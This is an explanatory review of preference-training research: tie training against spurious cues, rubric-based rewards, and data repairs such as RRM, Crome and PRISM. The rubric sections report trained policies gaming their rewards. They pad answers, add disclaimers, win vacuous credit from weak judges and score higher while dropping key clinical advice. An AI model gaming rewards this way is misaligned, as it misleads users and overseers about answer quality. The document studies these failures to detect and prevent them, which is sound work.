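Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a language model by having Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, choose between descriptions of two hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities. The descriptions also gave details that had no effect on its value, such as the street number, the age of the building, the size of the lobby and the number of employees. In training, better hotels nearly always had the more impressive details. The researchers then tested the model on hotels where this correlation held, was absent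 or was reversed.

They trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs, with or without ties, which were pairs of hotels of nearly equal value. In an informative tie, one hotel chosen at random had the most impressive details and the other had the least impressive. In a non-informative tie, the details followed the small remaining difference in value.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
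|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Ties, one in ten of them informative | 91% | 84% | 82% |
| Informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties made up 30 per cent of the training pairs, with about 2,140 added to the 5,000 other pairs. One sentence in the paper gives α as 0.3, which would mean 70 per cent ties, but the settings and results tables both imply 30 per cent.

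The row without ties is good evidence that correct labels are not enough to prevent a shortcut in practice. Every label followed the hotel's true value, and the descriptions included the price, distance and stars, yet accuracy fell by 28 points when the correlation reversed. Combining several numbers may have been harder to learn than recognising an impressive hotel. The model also went through the data only once, and the experiment did not vary the number of ordinary pairs, so longer training or more data might have reduced the problem.

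With informative ties, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when there was no correlation, probably because the reversed details are a fixed function of the hotel's value. Two hotels of similar value then have similar details, so a small remaining weight on the details rarely changes the choice. When the details are random, two hotels of similar value can have very different details, and the same small weight can change the choice.

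The models trained with ties saw more pairs than the model trained without them, and no control model was trained on additional ordinary pairs. The non-informative ties serve as a partial control, since they add the same number of pairs but gain 10 points less on the reversed test. They still account for more than half of the total improvement. The researchers attribute this to the random labels and the small differences in value.

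In a separate series of runs, making 10 per cent of the pairs ties raised accuracy when the correlation was reversed from 64.1 to 75.5 per cent. This was about half the gain from making 50 per cent of the pairs ties, which raised accuracy to 86.4 per cent.

### Ties that people find and ties that people make

Some annotation projects let people declare two answers equally good. The example with noisy cues suggests that training on these ties may do very little to reduce reliance on the spurious cue. Two answers of equal quality still differ on both cues, because each cue contains noise. A random label on such a pair therefore discourages the model from using the causal cue as well as the spurious one.

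In the example, these effects balance exactly because the original weights already accounted for the noise in each cue and the ties contain no other differences. If 30 per cent of the training pairs are ties of this kind, the weights fall from 0.16 and 0.76 to 0.15 and 0.71. Their ratio stays the same, so the model ranks every pair of answers as before.

Ties do help if the two answers have the same causal cue and differ only in the spurious one. An editor could make such a pair by changing an answer's style but not its content. The table assumes small score gaps and 30 per cent ties.

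| Ties added | Weight on causal cue | Weight on spurious cue | Accuracy while the correlation holds | Accuracy if it reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.76 | 86.9% | 19.5% |
| Pairs that happen to be equally good | 0.15 | 0.71 | 86.9% | 19.5% |
| Same causal cue, ordinary spurious differences | 0.30 | 0.44 | 84.9% | 41.9% |
| Same causal cue, squared spurious differences five times as large | 0.43 | 0.16 | 79.5% | 68.2% |

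Both kinds of edited tie lower accuracy when the correlation holds, because the spurious cue was informative in training. A model that used only the causal cue would score 75 per cent in both columns. A developer who checks only held-out pairs from the original source would conclude that tie training had made the model worse.

Real ties may not behave like those in the example. Raters might call two answers equal because their content is nearly the same, in which case the pair would work much like an edited one. But a large collection of "equally good" votes is not enough by itself.

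### Recognising a true tie

Tie training requires someone to recognise when two answers are equally good, but the difficulty of judging quality caused the original problem. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that true quality is hidden, so developers must estimate it from noisy human feedback or imperfect reward models.

They reply that the answers need only be close in quality, as long as they differ much more in their spurious features. They tested this in a linear simulation whose ties varied slightly in the causal features (variance 0.1) and strongly in the spurious ones (variance 5). Training on these ties still sharply reduced the spurious weights and moved the causal weights towards those of a model trained without any spurious features.

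This is a good answer to random mistakes in judging ties, but a consistent bias is more serious. Suppose a judge overrates confident answers, so that one extra unit of confidence makes up for half a unit of quality. When she calls two answers equal, the more confident one is worse. Training on her ties teaches the model to score the two equally, which it can do only by giving a unit of confidence half as much weight as a unit of quality, as she does.

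Tie training can still transfer a careful rater's judgement to a model that learned from hasty raters. If voters liked the long kettle answer for its confident tone, a chemist could pick pairs of answers that are equally accurate but differ in tone. Training on those pairs with random labels would reduce the weight the model gives to tone, but it would not remove any shortcut that also misleads the chemist.

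Making ties by editing answers is easier than finding them, because the editor only has to keep the quality the same. Moya and colleagues suggest editing the spurious feature directly if a developer knows what it is, and otherwise working through a list of suspected features, such as verbosity and formatting. If there are no suspected features, they suggest pairing answers written for other prompts, which is a form of data augmentation.

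Editing answers to create ties still depends on what counts as quality. Padding an answer with empty phrases leaves it tied with the original on accuracy, but someone reading the instructions while carrying them out would prefer the original. Random labels would teach the model to ignore padding when it should perhaps penalise it.

Random labels have an advantage over pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on such pairs, and their reward models moved further from human judgement on structure and sycophancy. A model can keep reducing its loss on these pairs by penalising the feature more heavily. On a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so penalising the feature beyond that point raises the loss. Ties can also reduce the weight on features nobody has thought of, if the answers in some of the pairs differ in those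 features.

### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties teach a model much more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October, work out how much each tie changes a model whose score is a weighted sum. If d is the difference in spurious features between the two answers and m is the model's score gap, then the average gradient from the tie is

(β/2) × tanh(m/2) × d

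The function tanh is zero at zero and levels off at 1, so a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally. This suggests a selection rule that takes little compute, which is to train a model on the ordinary pairs, score every available tie with it, and keep the ties with the largest score gaps. The researchers prove that, for small additions of ties, no other rule based only on score gaps does better on average if the spurious differences follow a suitable normal distribution. They also tried a more elaborate rule that estimates each tie's effect on the whole model, but it was usually no better.

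The researchers tested the rule on a new version of the hotel task and a task about safety. In the hotel task, each description left out part of the hotel's value, so the model had only a noisy signal of quality. In the safety task, the safe answer always won, and the researchers inserted small blue diamond emojis into both answers, usually more into the safe one. They made ties by replacing the winning hotel's irrelevant details in the first task and by removing the emojis from the safe answer in the second. Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 available ties. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct when the correlation reversed.

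| Ties used | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest score gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 75.5% |

Without ties, the model's accuracy on the reversed hotels was only 30.5 per cent, although every label was correct.

High accuracy under a reversed correlation can be misleading, because a model that had learned to dislike emojis would also do well. The researchers therefore tested the models with no correlation, where a bias in either direction lowers accuracy. Training on the 500 selected ties still gave higher accuracy than training on 500 random ones, by 92.9 to 85.7 per cent on hotels and by 81.3 to 77.5 per cent on emojis. On emojis, training on all the ties lowered accuracy under the original correlation from 96.1 to 92.6 per cent, the kind of drop expected from the noisy example.

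Qwen3-4B, a model with about three times as many parameters, also learned the shortcut. When trained without ties, it was right on only 12.7 per cent of the reversed hotel pairs. It reached 62.6 per cent with 500 selected ties, compared with 27.2 per cent with 500 random ones. These figures come from a single run.

It also mattered whether training started afresh. For the results in the table, Moya and colleagues used the first model only to choose the ties, then trained a new one on everything. When they instead continued training the first model on the hotel task with all the ties, its accuracy without a correlation rose from 73.4 to 86.9 per cent. But its average squared score gap on held-out ties also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas in the new model it fell to 0.5. The continued model became more accurate but no less sensitive to the irrelevant details, so accuracy alone would not have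 revealed the shortcut.

The researchers made all these ties by editing a feature they already knew to be spurious, so the two answers in each pair were equal in quality. If people judged the ties instead, they might call two answers equal when one is better. If the model correctly scores the better answer much higher, the pair has a large score gap, so the selection rule would tend to select it. Random labels on these mistaken ties would train the model to ignore real differences in quality.

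## Replacing preference labels with written rubrics

Training on ties still relies on people's votes. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must do, and reward the policy for meeting it. Rubrics are the most complete form of specification because their criteria produce the score, whereas a criterion attached to a preference pair only clarifies what the vote means. They are now a standard way to train models in medicine, science and other subjects where no program can check whether an open-ended answer is right.

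### From a checklist to a reward

Many later studies build on Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training a second language model, the judge, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was

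reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The table applies three of these weights to the kettle answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids false statements about limescale | 0.9 | Met | Not met |
| Warns against mixing vinegar with bleach | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
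| Explains how to slow the scale's return | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 | 1.0/1.9 = 0.53 |

The long answer wins despite its mistake about rust because the rubric gives the warning and the advice on prevention more combined weight than accuracy. A developer who disagrees can see which weight to change, which a label that records only the winner would not show.

The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. In the best rubric method, the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave one overall rating. This method outperformed the weighted sum, which the same study introduced. It did up to 31 per cent better than the simple judge, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics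 written by physicians. It also did up to 7 per cent better on a multiple-choice science test, which uses no rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

The reference answers also mattered. In a separate comparison on HealthBench, training on plain ratings led to a score of 23.9 per cent. Scores rose to 31.7 per cent when the judge giving the ratings could see a reference answer, and to 32.0 per cent with rubrics written without one. Rubrics written from reference answers reached 35.9 per cent, slightly more than the 34.8 per cent reached with the physicians' own rubrics.

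### How much of a preference can be written down

A rubric can only reward qualities that someone has put into words. In October 2026 *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* measured how much of human preference this leaves out. Its dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements come from real decisions, such as an editor accepting a paper or readers voting on a joke, and the researchers arranged them into 42 prediction tasks.

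The comparison covers three ways of predicting which texts succeed at each task. The first uses only computer programs, such as one that counts the software tests a code change fixes. The second adds criteria in ordinary language, such as "no stumbles read aloud" for a story, and a language model scores every text on each criterion. The third is an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the labels, which takes both the text and the scores as input.

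The researchers measured how well each method ranks successful texts above unsuccessful ones by AUC, another name for AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture is

share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5)

For upvotes on Reddit stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The share is therefore 0.165/0.292, or 57 per cent.

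This comparison is only fair if the list of criteria is close to complete. The researchers ran four automated search methods, which propose criteria after seeing examples, and also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written for other purposes. To estimate what they had missed, they borrowed a method from ecology. If most of the animals in a new catch already carry tags, few untagged ones are left. Here a repeated proposal plays the part of a tagged animal:

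value of unfound criteria ≤ gain from the last round × μ / (1 − μ)

where μ is the fraction of proposals in the last round that were new. If the last round raised AUC by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, further searching should add no more than 0.001. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the projected limit was 0.668. When the researchers cut their searches short and compared the bound with what later rounds had found, it held all 30 times.

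The bound assumes that valuable criteria tend to turn up early, and it covers only the kinds of criteria that these searches propose. No domain expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might suggest a criterion that no amount of automated searching would find.

### Which preferences resist being written down

Written criteria capture at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, taking each field as a whole. On individual tasks, they miss up to 26 per cent in mathematics and 28 per cent in coding. The gaps are largest in fiction and academic peer review, at 34 to 39 per cent.

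Even in mathematics, a reward based only on what a program can check would miss much of what readers want. On a mathematics forum, automated checks of correctness hardly predicted which answer the person asking would accept (AUC of at most 0.55), while written criteria, such as having no jumps in the argument, reached about 0.65.

The kind of label matters too. The researchers distinguish labels from experts who pick the best items in a pool, gatekeepers who accept or reject each item, and communities that vote on items or cite them.

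| Label | Who decides | Share captured by written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for academic papers | Experts | 64% |
| Acceptance of academic papers | Gatekeepers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | Community | 58% |
| "Best of" lists of stories | Experts | No gap |
| Upvotes on stories | Community | 57% |
| Upvotes on jokes | Community | About 85% |

Across fields, expert selections were the easiest to put into words and community votes the hardest. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). Jokes are an exception because they are judged by community vote but have a small gap.

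The paper's introduction calls humour highly articulable but also groups it with fiction and peer review, a group in which written criteria capture 61 to 85 per cent. These statements are compatible because humour is at the top of that range and the other two fields are at the bottom. Humour is harder to capture in programs, which recover only 34 per cent of what the written criteria capture, the lowest figure of the seven fields.

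The 85 per cent for jokes probably overstates how well anyone has explained them. One of the two strongest criteria was misdirection followed by a reveal, which is part of how jokes work. The other was shareability, and a judge that rates a joke's shareability is more or less predicting how people voted.

### Taste or an undetected shortcut

The trained model could outperform the criteria because it has learned taste that nobody has managed to write down, or equally because it relies on a shortcut. The researchers therefore tested every criterion they found. Some tests looked for signals from outside the text, such as the time of posting. One of these scrambled the words and checked whether the model could still predict the outcome. Other tests looked for indirect connections. For example, horror prompts might attract both first-person stories and upvotes, in which case first-person narration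 would predict votes without making a story better. A language model then judged whether each remaining feature was a plausible sign of quality.

The researchers removed spurious features from the text where they could. Where a feature was very common, they compared texts that matched on it, and otherwise they subtracted its effect from the scores. To check their tests, they planted artificial clues, including a footnote mark on 55 per cent of the successful jokes and 15 per cent of the others. The tests detected every planted clue.

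A planted footnote mark is much easier to find than a habit of style, though. On the Reddit stories, controlling for 70 spurious variables lowered the trained model's AUC by 0.05, and the projected floor is 0.73. The paper estimates the unwritten share for this task at 34 to 43 per cent, but at the projected floor it would be about 28 per cent, so spurious variables would account for a fair part of what first looked like taste.

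Two other results are harder to interpret than they seem. When the trained model and the criteria favoured different papers, the trained model picked the more cited one 4.4 times as often as the criteria did. Taste would produce this result, but so would a shortcut that predicts citations, because the test papers come from the same source as the training papers. The gap also grew with the number of voters. The researchers link this to knowledge that a group shares and cannot state, but large public votes also depend most on what people happened to see first.

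Two people read texts that the trained model rated much higher than the criteria did, and noticed clear writing, twists and novelty, which are all respectable reasons to like a text. But features based on their observations closed little of the gap between the model and the criteria, so the readers had not identified most of what the model was using. The researchers claim only to have ruled out other explanations, not to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge.

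What preference labels capture and a written rubric leaves out is probably a mixture of qualities worth rewarding, such as rhythm or voice, and quirks of the voting. Replacing the labels with a rubric discards both, so it removes the quirks at the expense of those qualities.

### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Even a good description of quality can make a poor reward if a policy can satisfy it easily. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from rubrics for 500 medical questions. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria that require the judge to verify correctness or that forbid something. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench also put most of their weight,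 76.1 per cent, on inclusion. This is understandable, since a writer can list what an answer about pregnancy should mention but can hardly list every false thing it might say.

The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on such rubrics, using a judge that agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92 per cent of criteria. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

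The panel of three models then compared answers from before and after training. When given the rubric, it chose the trained version on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without the rubric it chose the untrained version on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Even in the comparison without a rubric, the prompt instructed the judges to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. This instruction favours the untrained model. Few users would object to it, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal.

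Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false did not rise, so the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations from a single training run, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the rubric would prevent the decline.

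### Cheap criteria in clinical cases

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum of rubric scores. Telling a patient to drink water may earn as many points as correctly deciding whether the patient needs an ambulance, which is far harder. A policy that gets the decision wrong can make up the points with easy advice.

Before any training, the researchers tested this by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording the change in reward, in points out of 100. Merely rewording an answer raised the reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little.

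| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Adds an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Leaves out the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could drop its most important advice, mention one more medical term and come out ahead.

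As expected, training on that reward raised a four-billion-parameter model's coverage score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. The appropriateness score is based on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether a response clearly states an emergency referral. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

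The proposed remedy is a protocol-level rubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which names an error, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains.

Suppose a developer groups accuracy and the bleach warning in the kettle rubric, with a joint weight of 1.6, and leaves prevention on its own. The short answer now gets 0 because it lacks the warning, and the long one gets 0.3/1.9, or 0.16. Adding a one-line warning to the short answer would raise its reward to 0.84. Under the weighted sum, the same line would have raised it from 0.47 to 0.84, so grouping increases the reward for adding the last missing item. The long answer still gets points for prevention because the group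 scores are added together.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The lower limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but hardly helped, so length was more a symptom than the cause here. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that summing the criteria does harm in itself. Much of the remaining loss could still be due to the cause Mahmoud and colleagues prefer, that rubrics omit too many ways of going wrong.

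Protocol-level rubrics are clearly better than a weighted sum, but in medicine they have no real advantage over asking the judge for one overall score, which needs no grouping. Their advantage is larger in science, where they recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler alternatives. Neither method gets the medical model back to where it was before training. The model trained on protocol-level rubrics still wrote about 9,800 characters per answer, up from 3,000. Fine-tuning the original model on good example answers from the same dataset, without any rubric reward, gave an appropriateness score of 66.3.

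The effect also depends on the subject. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative writing. The researchers cannot yet explain the gain in creative writing.

### Credit for content that is missing

A policy can also gain reward when a weak judge misapplies the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their training with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three models on 83 per cent of medical criteria. At each stage, they checked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. The panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of these new credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Using a larger policy did not help, as models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge to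 a similar extent.

The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: accepting half of a two-part requirement, inferring something that wasn't in the answer, and accepting a related point in place of the right one. For example, it might credit an answer with warning about vinegar and bleach when the answer only contained advice to be careful with cleaning products. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

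In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) use the term "vacuous credit" for credit given for content that is missing from the response. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

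To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead and kept the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
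| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The control matters because judges sometimes change their verdicts after any edit. Compared with the control, deleting the content the criterion required reduced credit by only 11 percentage points with the older judge and 25 with the newer one. If GPT-5.5 left some of that content in, some of the remaining credit was correct, but it would have had to fail very often to explain this much remaining credit.

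The proposed remedy, MetaRubric, has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three, so an answer with scores of 1, 0 and 0.8 gets none for that criterion. The method also rewrites vague criteria during training. For example, it changes "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The new wording replaces the old one only if the resulting scores agree better with those of a panel of stronger judges.

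MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary rubric training, depending on the model. On the hardest HealthBench conversations, it raised scores by 2.5 to 3.2 points. Removing the evidence checks lowered one model's score on those conversations by 1.2 points, and freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2, so adapting the rubric seems to have contributed more than checking for evidence. Each result comes from a single training run. For one model, a different version of the training algorithm did slightly better on HealthBench than MetaRubric.

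### Changing the list at every step

A policy can also learn what the rubric itself rewards, since the same criteria are used at every training step and many are generic. If an opening bullet-point summary earns credit for good organisation, the policy can add one to every answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria from the reward at each training step. They score all answers to a given question on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stay comparable.

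When no rubric criteria were dropped during training, an eight-billion-parameter model improved on hard HealthBench conversations until about step 240, as scored by a stronger judge not used in training. That score then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Dropping half the criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points and raised the average score late in training by 7 points. On HealthBench, the largest gain was 3 points. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

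Randomly removing rubric criteria is less effective when some of them are near-duplicates. If two criteria both reward clear organisation and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, both are removed only 25 per cent of the time. Block Dropout, a variant that removes similar criteria together, raises this to 50 per cent and improved the results further in every setting tested.

Dropout slowed the decline more than it raised the best score, since the peaks with and without it were close. A developer who stopped training at the peak would get much of the benefit without dropout. Finding the peak normally takes a strong judge, which in this study cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed.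 In all four of their main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

### Where the shortcuts go

Unlike a reward model trained on votes, a fixed list of criteria cannot learn from the data to favor friendly openings. Unless a criterion mentions tone or tone affects the judge's verdicts, neither a friendly opening nor a resemblance to a popular chatbot raises an answer's score. People who disagree about the kettle answers also have to decide the weights openly, whereas pooling their votes would have set the weights by accident.

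Rubrics still reward length, though indirectly. The kettle rubric has no criterion for length, but each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion, and under a weighted sum with few penalties, trying rarely lowers the score. Disclaimers are the clearest example. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, the share of safety disclaimers that answers included rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent during training, a larger increase than for any other kind of criterion. Advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical answer and requires no understanding of the case. Meeting the criteria is therefore a weaker sign of quality once a policy is trained to meet them than it is in answers written for a reader.

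How far the shortcut moves to the judge depends on how well people write and test the criteria. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describe a careful procedure at Surge AI, a company that sells training data and so has an interest in the result. Experts write each criterion, then edit a sample answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too. One judge failed a poem for alliteration because it contained the words "his heart", so the expert rewrote the criterion to define alliteration. Editing the sample answer is much the same test as Fan and Yoon's deletions, but it happens before training, when the criterion can still be fixed.

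Training a four-billion-parameter model on 1,000 such tasks raised the share of criteria it met on new tasks by 15.5 percentage points. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests of instruction following. Those tests also use rubrics, so a policy that had merely become good at satisfying rubrics might score well on them too. A second experiment provides stronger support. Rubric training in a simulated company improved results on three outside tests of tool use by 4.5 to 7.4 points.

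Editing a sample answer can show that the judge misreads a criterion, but not that a criterion is missing. Missing criteria probably do less harm in tasks like these than in medical ones, because someone who asks for a work schedule with twenty constraints has already stated most of the criteria. When a parent types that the baby has a fever, the rubric's author has to supply all of them.

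## Correcting the data and the reward

A developer may already have hundreds of thousands of votes with no reasons attached, and writing a rubric for every question is expensive. Many methods keep those votes and change other things, such as the pairs around them, the training loss or the weight of each pair. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 repairs aimed at biases in preference training. Methods that keep the existing votes don't find out the reasons behind them, so developers need another basis for deciding that a feature doesn't matter.

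### Mixing answers across questions

*RRM* (2024) separates the qualities that make an answer good for a particular question from those that would look equally good in an answer to any question. For example, an explanation of limescale is useful only to someone who asked about limescale, while a friendly opening would fit an answer to any question.

The method adds pairs that match an answer to the question with a random answer to another question, and labels the on-topic answer as preferred. Suppose the longer answer is preferred in 60 per cent of the ordinary pairs. If both answers in each added pair were preferred under their own questions, each is equally likely to be the longer one, so length predicts the new labels half the time. With equal numbers of ordinary and added pairs, length predicts 55 per cent of all labels. The added pairs also weaken the link between the labels and tone,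 headings and unnoticed habits of style, so the developer doesn't need to identify these features in advance. Singhal and colleagues had already used similar pairs to weaken the link between score and length.

However, the added pairs are easy to rank. A model only has to check whether the answer is about kettles, so the pairs don't teach it whether limescale is rust.

Lamparth and colleagues report that a policy trained with the repaired reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5 per cent against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5 per cent for one trained with the ordinary reward model. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the approach is effective. But the 19-point gain in win rate may be due in large part to a weak starting point, since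 another team that used the same base model for its policy gained only 3.8 points.

### One answer, two edits

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Crome, a method that teaches a reward model what should change a score and what should not. For each question, a language model called the oracle proposes the attributes that determine an answer's quality. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse.

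If the oracle lists accuracy for the long kettle answer, its causal edit replaces the claim that limescale is a kind of rust with the fact that it is mostly calcium carbonate left behind by hard water. The edit determines the label, with the corrected version as the winner and the original as the loser, so no one votes on this pair.

The correction has also made the answer a few words longer, and the oracle may have tidied up a heading. A reward model could learn to reward those changes instead of the correction. Crome therefore makes the neutral edit by changing the question and leaving both versions of the answer unchanged.

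| Question | Answers compared | Label |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get limescale out of a kettle? | Corrected long answer and original long answer | The corrected one wins |
| How do I renew a passport? | The same two answers | Tie |

Neither version helps anyone renew a passport, so the correction no longer matters, and neither do the extra words or the heading. If Δ is the gap between the two scores, the loss on the tie is

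tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This equals the average loss from labelling the pair at random, so the neutral pairs work like the tie training described earlier, without anyone having to find two equally good answers.

This reasoning is incomplete, because a reward model also takes the question as input. It could learn to ignore headings in off-topic answers while still rewarding them in on-topic ones. The loss does not rule this out, so experiments are needed to show whether the indifference to headings carries over to on-topic answers.

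Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the oracle. They kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. The models in the table read both answers together and predict the winner, except in the second row.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
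| RewardBench, Bradley–Terry models | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Pairs whose correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the trained policy, adjusted for length | 52.4% | 56.2% | 59.9% |

A model that had learned to penalize long answers would also do well on the third row, so that row is weaker evidence against a length shortcut than it appears. With Crome, the policy's answers were only about 4 per cent shorter than with the ordinary reward model, which suggests that Crome did not overcorrect to that extent.

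With the causal edits alone, Crome scored 3.5 points higher than RRM on RewardBench, and adding the neutral pairs raised the lead to 5.4 points. Unrelated questions worked better than ties between an answer and its paraphrase, though such ties are a more obvious way to teach a model to ignore style. On RewardBench 2, Crome raised accuracy on factual questions from 58.7 to 65.3 per cent but lowered it on maths from 63.9 to 61.8 per cent.

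The trained reward model also scored 2.9 points higher than its oracle on RewardBench, so it did more than copy the oracle's judgments. It still depends on how the oracle defines quality, since accuracy fell significantly when the researchers replaced the oracle's lists with five surface attributes, such as emoji and formatting.

### Penalising a list of shortcuts

Ye and colleagues, whose definition of a shortcut appeared at the start, proposed a method called PRISM. It has nothing to do with the PRISM dataset of 1,400 users' ratings. The developer supplies ordinary preference pairs, a list of shortcuts and a way of measuring each one. The researchers counted characters for length and distinct words for variety of vocabulary, and had GPT-4o rate sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair becomes

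−log σ(score gap − λ₁K) + λ₂R

K is close to 1 when the two answers are alike on the listed features and close to 0 when they are very different. Subtracting it makes training steps larger on pairs that the shortcuts cannot explain. The effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. At a gap of 0.8, the step grows by at most 7 per cent.

R probably matters more. For each listed feature, it adds the square of that feature's correlation with the scores in the current batch, so a correlation of 0.6 with length adds 0.36. On RM-Bench, a benchmark built to expose reliance on style, the ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length. PRISM brought the correlations with length, tone and sycophancy close to zero.

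But a correlation of zero is not the same as indifference. Suppose completeness and length correlate at 0.8. A reward model that scored completeness perfectly and ignored length would still have a correlation of 0.8 with length, and the penalty would punish it. To reach zero, it would have to score

completeness − 0.8 × length

and so mark down the longer of two equally complete answers. The same logic makes helpfulness a strange item for the list, since most raters would say that helpfulness is what they are voting on.

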